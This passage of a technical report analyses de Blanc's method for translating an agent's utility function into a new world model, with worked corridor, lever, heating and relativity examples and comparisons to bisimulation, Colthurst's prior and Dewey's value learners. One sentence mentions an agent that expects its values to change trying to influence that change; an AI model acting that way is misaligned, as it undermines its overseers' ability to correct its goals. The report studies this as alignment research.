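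A method that matched sensor readings and ignored movement would have passed the test. The percept-based goal that de Blanc rejected would also have worked, since the agent could have tried to get the "right end" reading and had no way to manipulate its inputs in the corridor.

We can see how much the sensor matters by replacing it with one that gives the same reading everywhere. The agent still has some information about the ends of the corridor, because it cannot move past them. But the symmetric pair, which still scores 6.79, now has better competitors. One of them matches both new square 4 and new square 5 with old square 4:

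- φ sends new squares 1, 2 and 3 to the old squares with the same numbers, and new squares 4 and 5 to old square 4.
- φ⁻¹ sends old squares 1 and 2 to the new squares with the same numbers. It sends old square 3 to new square 3 with probability 0.75 and to new square 4 with probability 0.25, and divides old square 4 equally between new squares 4 and 5.

This pair scores about 5.02. It gives new squares 4 and 5 a utility of 1 each, so the agent would value being one step short of the right end as much as reaching it. De Blanc considered square 4 barely acceptable as a goal. The mirror image of this pair, which matches new squares 1 and 2 with the old left end, has the same score but gives a utility of 1 only to the right end. So without a useful sensor, the agent's goal could depend on which of these two pairs the program happened to find.

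With the original sensor, both pairs have an infinite score. For example, the first pair matches new square 4 entirely with old square 4. The old model always predicts a "right end" reading there, which new square 4 never gives.

### Moving the goal

A harder test keeps the original sensor but changes the agent's goal to standing in old square 3. The sensor gives the same reading in old square 2, so the agent has to use movement to tell the two squares apart.

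With the printed φ, the utilities of the five new squares are 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The fourth square is now the best, which is reasonable because, like old square 3, it is one step from the right end. But old square 3 was also two steps from the left end, as new square 3 is. If the charging point is at new square 3, the agent will go to the wrong place.

The two models don't determine which square is correct. The agent has learned that the corridor has one more square than it thought, but not where the extra square is. The charging point is in new square 4 if the extra square is to its left, and in new square 3 if the extra square is to its right.

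The method's score does not settle the question either. The symmetric pair treats the new middle square as the extra one and divides it between its neighbours in the old corridor. Another pair treats new square 4 as the extra one:

- φ sends new squares 1, 2 and 3 to the old squares with the same numbers, divides new square 4 equally between old squares 3 and 4, and sends new square 5 to old square 4.
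- φ⁻¹ sends old squares 1 and 2 to the new squares with the same numbers. It sends old square 3 to new square 3 and old square 4 to new square 5, each with probability 0.71, and sends the remaining 0.29 of each to new square 4.

This pair predicts movement better than the symmetric pair but, unlike the symmetric pair, makes some mistakes about sensor readings. The two differences cancel exactly, so both pairs have the same score formula and the same minimum, about 6.79. The mirror image of the second pair, which treats new square 2 as the extra one, also has this score. The table gives the translated utilities for all three pairs.

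| Extra square | Utilities if the goal was old square 4 | Utilities if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|
| New 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| New 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0 |
| New 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0 |

If the goal was the right end, new square 5 is best under all three pairs, although one of them gives half the utility to the square next to it. If the goal was old square 3, new square 4 is best under two pairs and new square 3 is best under the other.

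Each of the three pairs is a local optimum. For example, the score rises to about 7.3 halfway between the pair that adds a square in the middle and the pair that adds new square 4. These pairs may be among the "several local optima" that de Blanc found, but he does not describe the results of the other nine runs. Another pair could also have a lower score than all three.

Researchers have met similar difficulties when merging the states of a Markov chain into groups. One method starts with random groups and moves one state at a time to whichever group gives the lowest cost. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) reports that, in preliminary work, cost functions of this kind seemed to have many local optima, so the search needed several runs.

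Running the search again helps when one local optimum is better than the others, as in the lamp example, but not when several are tied. If the program keeps the pair with the lowest score, its choice between these three pairs will depend on tiny differences in how close each run came to the minimum. The printed result was still 0.09 nats above that minimum, so a run that got closer to one of the other two pairs would have replaced it. If the agent wants to stand in old square 3, its goal would then depend on the random numbers the program started with.

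## Does the criterion meet its author's own requirements?

De Blanc asks that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, that it be an isomorphism when the models are isomorphic, and that it be nearly an isomorphism when they are nearly isomorphic. He does not check his score against these requirements. The corridor test cannot settle whether the score meets the second requirement, because corridors of four and five squares are not isomorphic.

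Smaller models show that the score only partly meets the requirements. A mapping can get a perfect score of 0 without being an isomorphism. If the old model is symmetric, no method that picks a single φ can satisfy both of the first two requirements. The models and calculations in this section are this report's own, and the calculations use the corrected formula.

### A perfect score for the wrong mapping

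Suppose an agent's old model has two states, Heads and Tails, and one action, which tosses a coin. Each toss gives Heads or Tails with probability 0.5, regardless of the previous state. The sensor gives the same reading in both states, so the agent can't tell them apart. Heads has a utility of 1 and Tails has a utility of 0. The new model is identical except that its states are named P and Q.

| What φ does | Utilities of P and Q | Best score |
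|---|---|---|
| Sends P to Heads and Q to Tails | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Sends P to Tails and Q to Heads | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Sends each to Heads or Tails with probability 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

All three score 0 because the old model predicts an even split after a toss from either old state, and the return map only has to turn that into an even split between P and Q. The score is 0 for any probability p of φ sending P to Heads, as long as φ sends Q there with probability 1 − p. Only p = 0 and p = 1 give an isomorphism. A search that starts from random mappings will usually stop at a value between 0 and 1, so the method fails the second requirement.

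The failure does no harm here because the expected utility of a toss is 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5 for every p, so no plan becomes better or worse.

It starts to matter when the agent has a little control. Suppose that in both models a gentle toss leaves the coin as it was with probability 0.55, and a hard toss does so with probability 0.45. Only the two one-to-one mappings now score 0, but the fully mixed mapping scores 0.04 nats and makes the agent indifferent between the two tosses. De Blanc's program stopped 0.09 nats above the lowest known score in the corridor example, so a search with that accuracy could return the fully mixed mapping and leave the agent without its goal.

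### What a "stay" action adds

Now suppose the agent has a lever with two positions, Up and Down, and two actions. "Stay" leaves the lever where it is and "switch" moves it to the other position. The sensor again gives the same reading in both states, and the new model is again a copy with states P and Q.

This time a perfect score requires φ to be one-to-one. "Stay" changes nothing in either model, so the translated prediction φ⁻¹T₀φ reduces to φ⁻¹φ, which must return P to P and Q to Q with certainty. If φ sent P partly to Up and partly to Down, the return map φ⁻¹ would have to send both Up and Down to P, and Q would also come back as P. So φ must send each new state to a single old one. It must also send P and Q to different old states, because otherwise φ⁻¹φ would give the same result for both.

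However, as with the lamp without a light sensor, P can match either position with a score of 0. If Up had a utility of 1 and the agent now believes it is in P, it should stay if P is matched to Up and switch if P is matched to the other position. The coin's ties were harmless, but here the choice between tied mappings reverses what the agent does.

Without the "stay" action, two models that are not isomorphic can score 0. Suppose the agent's only action always switches the lever in the old model and never moves it in the new one. Let φ send P to Up and Q to Down, and let the return map send Up to Q and Down to P. Starting from P, φ gives Up, the old model predicts Down, and the return map supplies a second switch by giving P, as the new model predicts. The other comparisons also match, so the score is 0.

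This can happen because no term in the score requires φ⁻¹ to undo φ. One repair is to give both models an imaginary action that leaves every state unchanged. The argument above works for any number of states, so a perfect score would then always mean an isomorphism. For the coin, the fully mixed mapping would score at least 2.77 instead of 0. De Blanc noticed that his two mappings nearly undid each other in the corridor, and this repair would make that property part of what the program optimizes for. The repair would not remove the lever's tie.

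### Symmetry and the first requirement

The tie follows from the requirement that φ depend only on structure. Swapping the names Up and Down leaves the old model's matrices unchanged, so a method that uses only the matrices must return the same φ. It must therefore match P equally strongly with Up and Down, and likewise for Q. The only φ that does this sends each new state to each old state with probability 0.5. But this φ is not an isomorphism, and it scores at least 8 ln 2, or about 5.55.

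So for the lever, any method that always returns one φ must break one of the first two requirements. The same is true for any old model with a symmetry, meaning a way of exchanging its states that leaves every matrix unchanged. De Blanc's method returns an isomorphism, but which one depends on the random starting point rather than on the structure of the models.

Most models have no such symmetry, because the two models share their actions and sensor readings, and nobody can relabel those. A mirror image of the corridor, for example, turns every step to the left into a step to the right. Since "left" is a fixed command to the agent's motors, the mirror image is a different model, even if the sensor reads the same everywhere. (The tied mappings in the corridor arose for another reason, which was that the models do not say where the extra square is.)

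A sensor that only just breaks a tie gives little protection against choosing the reversed mapping. Suppose the lever's sensor reads "high" with probability 0.51 in Up and 0.49 in Down, and the new model gives the same figures for P and Q. The reversed mapping scores about 0.003, against 0 for the right one. If the agent had estimated the new figures from experience and got 0.49 and 0.51, the reversed mapping would score 0 and be chosen.

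A designer relying on φ can check for this danger in advance. If the old model has a symmetry, the tie is harmless as long as the utility function gives the exchanged states the same utility. Otherwise, the designer needs information from outside the two models. The agent's own beliefs might provide it. If the agent was sure that the lever was Up just before it changed models, and the current state in the new model is P, then P should probably match Up. De Blanc's score cannot use this information because his models consist only of transition and output matrices, with no starting state.

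### How bisimulation differs

De Blanc uses "bisimulation" to mean that each model can simulate the other through φ and φ⁻¹. Bisimulation in its usual sense is a weaker condition than the one his score imposes.

Larsen and Skou gave the standard definition of bisimulation for probabilistic systems in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)* (1989). *On Probabilistic Applicative Bisimulation and Call-by-Value λ-Calculi (Long Version)* (2014) gives it for systems with several actions, and *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) gives it for systems whose states carry visible labels. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* adds that anything else an observer can see, such as rewards, must match too.

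The definition sorts the states of both models into classes, and states in the same class must give the same readings, as in the pairings described earlier. The condition on transitions is that, for any two states s and t in the same class, every action x and every class C,

Σ Tˣ(u | s) = Σ Tˣ(u | t)

where the sums run over the states u in C. Only the totals for whole classes have to agree, whereas de Blanc's score compares single states.

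A bisimulation can be found without a random search. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a procedure from Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) that starts with all the states in one class. It splits a class whenever its states differ in their rewards or in their chances of moving into another class, and stops when no class needs splitting. For de Blanc's models, sensor readings could replace rewards.

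### The charge for extra detail

In the smallest example of the difference, the old model has one state, Room, and the new model has two, Tick and Tock, which alternate at every step. There is one action, and the sensor reads the same in all three states. The splitting procedure therefore leaves the three states in one class, so the models are bisimilar.

φ has no choice but to send Tick and Tock to Room. The return map sends Room to Tick with some probability q and to Tock with probability 1 − q. From Tick, the correct next state is Tock, which gets a probability of 1 − q. From Tock, the correct next state is Tick, which gets q. The other terms are all zero, so the score is

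−ln q − ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.5, where it equals 2 ln 2, or about 1.39 nats. No pair of mappings gives a lower value, even though the models are bisimilar.

When k look-alike states follow one another in a ring, the lowest score is k ln k, or about 23 for ten states. But if Tick and Tock each led to either state with probability 0.5, the score would be 0. The criterion therefore penalizes extra detail that the new model can predict and the old one cannot, rather than extra states as such.

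De Blanc's criterion relaxes isomorphism rather than bisimulation. A score of 0 is always possible when the models are isomorphic, but when they are only bisimilar, the best possible score can be far from 0.

Amjad, Blöchl and Geiger (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for Kullback-Leibler Markov Aggregation*, compare two penalties for replacing a large Markov chain with a small one, and their comparison helps to explain why de Blanc might want such a penalty. The first is zero for a grouping of states only if the grouped process is itself a Markov chain, which makes the two chains bisimilar. However, it is also zero for a useless mapping that ignores the original state. The second is the predictive information that the grouping loses, which is the information that the present state gives about the next one in the large chain, minus the same quantity for the small chain. A mapping that ignores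 the original state loses all of this information, so it gets the highest possible penalty.

The second cost is closely related to de Blanc's score. If Tick and Tock change places with probability 0.9 instead of always, the first cost is 0 and the second is about 0.37 nats. De Blanc's score is about 0.74 nats, exactly twice the second cost, because de Blanc sums over the two states while Amjad and colleagues average over them.

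De Blanc could have avoided the charge by leaving out the return map and requiring instead that translating a new state and then applying the old model give nearly the same result as applying the new model and then translating, so that T₀ˣφ is close to φT₁ˣ. For Tick and Tock, the two would agree exactly. But for the lever they would also agree if φ sent every state to both positions with probability 0.5, since both sides would then always be an even split. Without a useful sensor, this requirement would not distinguish that empty mapping from a good one, whereas the return map rules it out.

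*Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (Geiger, Petrov and colleagues, 2013) also translates a small chain back to the large chain's states, but its KL measure of the loss is zero when the grouped process is exactly a Markov chain, a property known as lumpability. This is possible because the method splits each group's probability among its states using the large chain's one-step transition probabilities, so the split can differ between starting states. De Blanc's return map has to use one fixed split for each old state, which is why even the exact pairing of the two kinds of warm room had a positive score.

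### When extra detail changes the goal

The penalty matters because a program can sometimes lower it by matching the wrong things. It would not matter much if it added the same amount to every candidate mapping.

Suppose the heating controller can heat or idle, and has a poor thermometer that reads "high" with probability 0.6 in a warm room and 0.4 in a cold one. The table gives the probability that the room will be warm after one step.

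| Present state | After heating | After idling |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Cold | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The new model makes the same predictions about warmth, but it also records whether the controller is in the north or south wing of a building, so it has four states. The wing never changes. Matching the new states with the old ones by warmth is an exact bisimulation and obviously the right translation. But the old model cannot predict the wing, so it gives the correct one a probability of 0.5. The resulting penalty is ln 2 for each of the four new states and each of the two actions, about 5.55 in total, and no return map gives a lower total with this φ.

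Now let φ send both north-wing states to Warm and both south-wing states to Cold. Let the return map send Warm to the north wing and Cold to the south wing, each with probability 0.9, and split each wing's probability equally between its warm and cold states. This pair of maps is useless for predicting warmth, but it gives the correct wing a probability of 0.70 or 0.78 because Warm and Cold tend to persist in the old model. Its score is about 4.44, well below 5.55.

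The correct mapping therefore cannot be the one with the lowest score. A third mapping may score lower than both. But if the program returned the mapping just described, an agent that used to want a warm room would now want to be in the north wing. Neither action can move it there, so it would have no reason to turn on the heating.

A better sensor helps. If the thermometer were right 80 per cent of the time, the mapping by wing would score about 6.28 and rank below the mapping by warmth. The risk of choosing the wrong mapping is greatest when the agent's sensors say little about what it values and the new model contains some other, very predictable fact.

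*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) distinguishes metrics that compare transition models directly from bisimulation metrics, which count a difference in transitions only if it leads to a difference in rewards. De Blanc's score compares transitions directly, so it counts the wing even though the wing has no effect on warmth. A comparison based on rewards would ignore the wing, but the agent has no rewards for its new states until it has found φ.

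Bisimulation would not be a good replacement either. Fatmi and colleagues point out that if all states carry the same label, they are all bisimilar. With the lever's uninformative sensor, bisimulation would pair both new positions with both old ones, and in a corridor where all the readings were alike, it would pair every new square with every old one. De Blanc's score reduces the lever's possibilities to two and can use the corridor's end walls. An agent whose goal is about hidden states needs a method that takes hidden structure into account, and the penalty for extra detail is a side effect of doing so.

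### Models that nearly match

De Blanc thought his third requirement was the one relevant in practice. Suppose the old model describes a room that is either Cold or Warm and never changes. In the new model, the room switches state with a small probability ε at each step. There is one action, and the sensor identifies the state with certainty.

The obvious one-to-one mappings score infinity, because the old model gives zero probability to a switch that the new model allows. The score becomes finite if the return map sends each old state to the wrong new state with a small probability. With ε = 0.01, a probability of about 0.003 lowers the score to about 0.042. For small ε, the lowest score is roughly 4.2 × ε, so it goes to zero as the models become alike.

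In this pair, φ remains exactly one-to-one, and the utilities stay at 1 and 0. An equally good pair puts the leak in φ instead and gives utilities of about 0.997 and 0.003. Either would be fine in practice, so the third requirement holds here.

A well-known measure based on bisimulation does worse on a similar example. Fatmi and colleagues compare a state that the system never leaves with one that it leaves, with probability ε at each step, for a state with a different label. The "probabilistic bisimilarity distance" between the two is 0 when ε is 0, but 1, the maximum, for any positive ε, because the system is then certain to leave the second state eventually. They warn that merging such states may be unsafe if the probabilities are not known precisely.

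De Blanc's score avoids the jump because it compares the models over only one step, so it can miss large differences in the long run. With ε = 0.01, a room that starts out warm has a 57 per cent chance of being warm after 100 steps in the new model, but is certain to be warm in the old one. This is less of a problem for φ than for merging states, because the agent uses φ only to look up utilities and plans with the new model, which includes the leak.

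The criterion fails the third requirement when the models differ in their sensors. The thermometer's rare "error" reading gave every candidate a score of infinity, and would do so even if the models were otherwise identical. A leaky return map cannot help, because the old model's predicted readings do not pass through it. A hill-climbing program would then find no small change that improved the score, and might return the random mappings it started with.

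## Does the translated utility function express what the agent valued?

A program could find a good φ and still give the agent the wrong goal. The mapping links each new state to old ones, and averaging the old utilities is only one way to use that link. Colthurst loves the premise of de Blanc's paper, but thinks the result "probably isn't the utility function the robot really wants". The calculations in this section are this report's own, except for Colthurst's figures.

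### A slope becomes a staircase

Colthurst imagines an agent on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. The utility of each position is its number, so the agent wants to reach the far end. It then learns that the line has a hundred positions, and φ sends each new position x to x/10, rounded down. Positions 0 to 9 now have utility 0, positions 10 to 19 have utility 1, and so on up to utility 9 for positions 90 to 99.

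The agent gains nothing by moving from 40 to 49, then gains a full unit at 50. At 90 it has no reason to go on, although it is nine steps from the end. Colthurst compares this to aliasing, the jagged result of describing something smooth with too few samples. He would prefer a smooth function such as x/10.

Not every staircase is a mistake, though. The heating controller gives both kinds of warm room a utility of 1, which is presumably what its builders want. "Warm" is a condition that a room either meets or doesn't, while the numbers on the line measure progress towards something. A utility function is a list of numbers in both cases, and it doesn't record whether those numbers measure progress or mark a condition as met.

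### Does a chance mapping remove the steps?

The reply under Colthurst's post was that φ is probabilistic, so the averages can change gradually from one new state to the next. De Blanc's printed corridor mapping supports this. If the four old squares have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new middle square has a value of about 0.503 × 2 + 0.496 × 3 ≈ 2.5. The five new squares then have values of about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, so no two neighbours are equal.

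The steps are uneven, however, so the agent now has preferences about risk that nobody gave it. It used to be indifferent between square 2 for certain and an even chance of squares 1 and 3. In the new corridor, square 2 is worth 2 and the same gamble is worth 1.75, so the agent prefers certainty. Near the right end it prefers to gamble, because square 4 is worth 3 and an even chance of squares 3 and 5 is worth 3.25.

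We also cannot conclude from one corridor that the search will usually produce a gradual φ. The search divided the middle square only because that square had no counterpart in the old corridor. When the new states fall neatly into groups, the best φ can be completely sharp.

Colthurst's example becomes such a case if we add actions. Suppose the agent has a dial with a hundred settings, each of which takes it directly to one position on the line. In the old model, settings 40 to 49 all lead to position 4. In the new model, setting 40 leads to position 40, setting 41 to position 41, and so on. The sensor gives the same reading everywhere.

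From any starting point, setting 47 puts the agent at new position 47, which φ translates into an old position. In the old model, setting 47 always leads to position 4, so the penalty is zero only if φ sends 47 entirely to 4. The same argument fixes φ for every other position. φ doesn't affect the rest of the score, because in the old model, as in the new one, the result of a setting doesn't depend on where the agent starts. The best φ is therefore Colthurst's rounding rule, which makes the agent indifferent between settings 90 and 99. The reply is right that de Blanc's definition allows a smooth translation, but his criterion does not always yield one.

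### A prior over utility functions

Colthurst's remedy, which he calls "Bayesian anti-aliasing", starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all the utility functions the agent might have on the new states. The agent adopts the most probable function that still averages back to the old values. In symbols, it chooses the U₁ with the highest prior probability such that, for every old state i,

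average of U₁(j) over all j with φ(j) = i equals U(i)

His suggested x/10 doesn't quite meet this condition, since it averages 0.45 over the first ten positions instead of 0. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this, and adding or subtracting a constant never changes which plan is best.

He lists three things the prior might favour:

- Smoothness means that states the agent can easily move between should have similar utilities.
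- Symmetry means that exchanging states in a way that fits the agent's actions should leave the utilities unchanged.
- Simplicity means that a short, fast program should be able to compute the utilities.

Each of these still has to be written as a formula, and the choice of formula affects the result. For example, a shorter line might have three old positions worth 0, 1 and 2, each of which splits into two. The table shows the best utilities for this line under three reasonable measures of roughness.

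| What the prior penalises | Utilities of the six new positions |
|---|---|
| Total size of the steps | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 (tied with others) |
| Total of the squared steps | −0.14, 0.14, 0.71, 1.29, 1.86, 2.14 |
| Changes in slope | −0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 |

Only the last row gives the straight line that Colthurst wanted. He describes smoothness as keeping |U(x) − U(y)| small for nearby states, but the most literal version of that, in the first row, allows a staircase.

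A smoothness prior can also introduce preferences the agent did not have. When the controller heats a cold room, the room is twice as likely to become Warm-1 as Warm-2. If the prior penalises squared differences in proportion to the chance of moving between states, Warm-1 gets a utility of about 0.92 and Warm-2 about 1.08. The controller now prefers Warm-2 only because Warm-1 is easier to reach from a cold room.

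One problem with the averaging condition is that a new state's value can depend on how finely the new model divides the other states. Suppose the old state Warm, worth 1, splits into one comfortable room and nine kinds of burning room. If the burning rooms are worth 0, the comfortable room must be worth 10 to keep the average at 1. If the model distinguished only two kinds of burning room, the comfortable room would be worth 3. The condition also has no clear meaning if φ divides a new state between old ones. One could instead weight the average by the return map, which works well in the corridor. With the symmetric pair of mappings and either of the last two penalties, the squares are worth 1, 1.80, 2.5, 3.20 and 4, which is much closer to even spacing.

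Economists who study agents with changing concepts impose weaker conditions than Colthurst's. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2018) derives rules for revising utilities from six axioms of rational choice. His rule for surviving outcomes allows their utilities to be shifted and rescaled together, but it doesn't determine the utilities of outcomes that replace an old one. If ten finer outcomes replace Warm, the rule does not require their average utility to be 1. Steele and Stefansson argue that even for beliefs, there is no general notion of a conservative change when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities. Colthurst's condition is a reasonable design choice, but it doesn't seem to follow from rationality alone.

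De Blanc acknowledges the largest gap, which is that the prior needs a source. He calls this source "meta-preferences", but immediately says that this is only a name and doesn't explain how to construct them. He leaves it to the designer to supply good ones. He jokes that evolution gave him a utility function about eating sugar and fearing spiders, but no adequate way to translate it into one over quantum wave-functions.

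### Learning the values instead

Colthurst says his approach is very similar to Daniel Dewey's. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey argues that agents built to maximise rewards will often pursue goals that conflict with people's. He proposes *value learners*, which can learn and maximise a utility function that they don't know at first, if their designers tell them what counts as evidence about it.

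Both proposals treat the right utility function as unknown. But Colthurst's agent can use only the old utilities, and it settles on one function when its model changes, while a value learner could keep looking for evidence. If the learner stopped at position 90 and its builders told it to continue, it would learn that they wanted a slope, which a general preference for smooth functions could not establish.

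This does not remove the need for translation. If the designers define evidence as "what the builders approve of", the agent has to identify the builders and their approval in each new model. If they define it as certain sensor readings, the agent may have a reason to produce those readings itself, and de Blanc objected to rewards on the same grounds.

An agent that expects its values to change may also try to influence the change. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a design meant to avoid this. The agent maximises one utility function before a transition and another after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. Colthurst's version has less need for such a design if the designers fix the prior in advance, but then it can't correct a bad prior later.

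### Does the evidence supply the mapping?

Colthurst's smaller objection is that the agent shouldn't need to search for φ. He thinks that almost any evidence strong enough to make an agent change its theory would also strongly suggest how the old states relate to the new ones. Special relativity, for example, limited velocities to the speed of light, but it also explained how to combine velocities and how acceleration changes them.

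A good objection to de Blanc's corridor example is that the agent may know where the extra square is. If it discovered the fifth square by finding a gap between old squares 3 and 4, three of the tied mappings would no longer be tied, but de Blanc's score cannot take this information into account. An agent that only counted its steps from one end to the other would still face the tie.

Moving from classical mechanics to relativity is ambiguous because there is more than one way to map old speeds to new ones. Suppose a spacecraft's goal is to go as fast as possible, with utility equal to its classical speed. One mapping matches speeds by their measured value, so 0.9c stays 0.9c. Another matches them by the effort needed to reach them. If steady acceleration for a given time on the craft's own clock would classically bring it to speed w, it actually reaches c × tanh(w/c), so w maps to that speed.

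| Actual speed | Matched by measured speed | Matched by effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.5c | 0.55c |
| 0.9c | 0.9c | 1.47c |
| 0.99c | 0.99c | 2.65c |

Velocity and rapidity (multiplied by c) agree closely at everyday speeds, but going from 0.9c to 0.99c adds 0.09c to the first and about 1.17c to the second. An agent deciding how much fuel to burn on that increase needs to know which one its builders meant it to value.

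Some discoveries don't need a mapping. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, discuss the finding that light from a moving flashlight travels no faster than light from one at rest. They treat it as a new link between an act and a consequence that people could already describe but had thought impossible. The agent's beliefs change, but its utilities for the consequences can stay the same.

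Other discoveries remove something the agent valued without providing a replacement. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on it. The evidence that undermined the belief need not show what should replace serving God. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers on AI usually pick crises whose resolution seems moderately obvious, and relativity is probably one of these.

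De Blanc expected that in practice an agent would have a probability distribution over many models, and that a program would translate the utility function into all of them before anyone turned the agent on. The agent would not have discovered anything yet, so a mapping would have to come from the models or the programmers. Colthurst's advice is sound when a good mapping is available, but in practice there may not be one, and that is when de Blanc's search is most useful.

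### A score that ignores the stakes

The search for φ ignores utilities, so it penalizes the same error equally whether the state involved matters enormously or not at all.

Suppose old square 2 of the corridor holds a charging point worth 100, old square 3 holds a pit worth −100, and both ends are worth 0. The printed φ translates the two ends exactly, although they have the same utility and the agent has no need to tell them apart. It blurs the charging point and the pit together, giving the new middle square a utility of about 0.7. The agent would rate that square slightly above either end, whether it held the charging point, the pit or bare floor.

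Keeping utilities out of the search makes sense because what a new state corresponds to should not depend on what the agent would like it to be. If a program rewarded mappings that led to high utilities, it could match every new state with the charging point, and the agent would then value every state as highly as the charging point.

A designer could use the utilities more cautiously, to check the result. For each new state, a program can calculate the standard deviation of the utilities of its matched old states. When the goal was the right end of the corridor, this was zero for every square. With the pit, it is zero for four squares and about 100 for the middle one, which is a clear reason to investigate. Adding the standard deviation to the score as a penalty would be less helpful, because φ would then tend to match the middle square with either the charging point or the pit, even though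 the models give no reason to choose between them.

### When the average is not a matter of doubt

Averaging would be right if the agent were unsure whether the middle square was the old charging point or the old pit, but φ can divide a state for other reasons. In the corridor, φ divides the state because the method uses a four-square model to imitate five squares, so the 0.503 is not an estimate of the chance that the middle square is old square 2.

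If the pit is worth −1,000, the middle square gets about −446. But if that square is bare floor, like the ends, its value should be 0, and the agent would try very hard to avoid a harmless square.

Treating φ as doubt also leaves out an agent's usual response to doubt, which is to gather information. An agent that was unsure whether the middle square held a pit would want to look before stepping there. After the translation it has nothing to find out, because the −446 is assigned to the square itself. No observation will change that number, however well the new model describes the square. To make the agent look, its designers would have to keep several possible mappings and have the agent choose between them using evidence, which is closer to Dewey's approach than to de Blanc's.

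### A resource the old model lacked

Colthurst's last example is a robot that is risk-averse about a resource X. It prefers a guaranteed amount of X to an even chance of twice as much. The robot then discovers a second resource, Y. He argues that only meta-preferences or knowledge of how far Y can substitute for X will make it risk-averse about Y too, and that there is no predetermined right answer.

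Suppose the robot's old states are amounts of resource X from 0 to 100, with utility √x, and its new states list amounts of both X and another resource, Y. If φ ignores Y, the robot doesn't care about Y. If φ counts each unit of Y as a unit of X, up to the limit of 100, the robot is risk-averse about Y as well. De Blanc's criterion would choose between such mappings by how Y behaves and what the sensors show. But whether a resource behaves like X doesn't determine how much the builders value it.

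Whatever φ is chosen, each new state's utility is an average of old utilities, so no new state can be worth more than the best old one or less than the worst. A robot with 100 units of X already has a utility of 10 if φ matches that state with its old counterpart, and no quantity of Y can improve on it. Karni and Vierø give syphilis, which Europeans first encountered after the discovery of the New World, as an example of a new consequence. They point out that two acts that look the same on the old states may differ once someone discovers a new consequence, and that a person may then strictly prefer one of them. If the new consequence is worse than anything in the old model, de Blanc's translation can't give it a low enough utility. Colthurst's prior can go outside the old range, as two of the three smooth functions for the six positions do, but someone still has to decide how bad the disease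 is.

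## What did the paper leave unsolved?

At the end of his paper, de Blanc lists four extensions for others to work on. They concern agents whose sensors or motors change, models with time steps of different lengths, models with continuous states, and efficient searches for large, structured models. He then raises some philosophical problems, including how people cope with ontological crises. He gives each only a sentence or two, so the examples and calculations below are this report's own unless a source is named.

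### New sensors and motors

The score compares the two models for each action and sensor reading, so both models must use the same readings. Suppose engineers replace the lamp agent's light sensor with a thermometer that reads "hot" in P and "cool" in Q. The score can't compare the models because the old one predicts "light" and "dark", while the new one predicts "hot" and "cool".

A program that leaves out the sensor terms and scores only the dynamics could reverse the agent's goal, because without the light sensor nothing links P with On rather than Off. Searching for a match between the readings as well does not help, because "hot" can pair with either "light" or "dark", and each choice fits one of the two matchings perfectly. People know that lamps give off heat, but neither model contains that fact.

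New motors cause a similar problem. The mirror image of the corridor counted as a different model only because "left" was a fixed command. If a new body has two unfamiliar commands, the program has to guess which old command each one matches. If the sensors are new too, the corridor matches its mirror image as well as it matches itself, and the agent might walk to the wrong end. Guessing also takes time, since ten old commands can be paired with ten new ones in about 3.6 million ways.

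Much of this is avoidable if the agent keeps its old sensor while it learns the new model. The new model can then predict the old readings as well as the new ones, and the program can use them to find φ before anyone removes the sensor.

### Different time steps

Suppose the old heating model moves in one-minute steps and the new one in half-minute steps. A program can reproduce an old step by applying the new model twice, but it has to select the controller's action for each half-minute.

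In this new model, half a minute of heating warms a cold room with probability 0.7, and half a minute of idling does so with probability 0.1. A warm room always stays warm if heated, and stays warm with probability 0.9 if not. In the old model, a cold room has a 0.9 chance of being warm after one "heat" step.

| Actions in the two half-minutes | Chance that a cold room ends up warm | Divergence from the old model (nats) |
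|---|---|---|
| Heat, heat | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| Idle, heat | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Heat, idle | 0.66 | 0.16 |

The obvious mapping looks excellent if the old command kept the heater on for the whole minute, but much worse if it sent a short pulse, and the old matrices do not record which it did.

The other direction is harder because the program needs the old model's predictions for half a minute, so it has to find a matrix that gives the old transition matrix when applied twice. Heating has such a matrix, in which Cold stays Cold with probability √0.1, or about 0.32. The lever's "switch" action doesn't have one. A lever that starts Up must be Down after two half-steps. If it could still be Up halfway, Up would have to lead to Down for certain in the second half-step. The same would then hold in the first half-step, so the lever couldn't be Up halfway after all. It must therefore be Down halfway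 and stay Down. But a lever that starts Down has to end Up, so Down cannot always stay Down. The "stay" action has too many such matrices, since doing nothing twice and switching twice both leave the lever where it started.

Statisticians know this problem well. *Stochastic pth root approximation of a stochastic matrix* (2023) notes that a suitable matrix for a fraction of a step might not exist, and proposes two ways to compute an approximate one. Some Markov chains come from a continuous-time process, which guarantees a matrix for every fraction of a step. Even then, according to *Discrete-time Markov chains with random observation times* (2025), the process may not be unique.

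A program could use an approximate half-step, but the score would then include an error unrelated to the mapping. It could instead compare the models only over whole minutes, which would ignore the new model's predictions about the middle of each minute.

### Continuous states

Now suppose the corridor is a continuous line instead of a row of squares. The agent thought it was four metres long, but it is five, and each move covers one metre. A natural φ shrinks the new corridor evenly to fit the old one. A one-metre move in the old corridor then translates back into 1.25 metres in the new one, so away from the walls each prediction is wrong by 25 centimetres.

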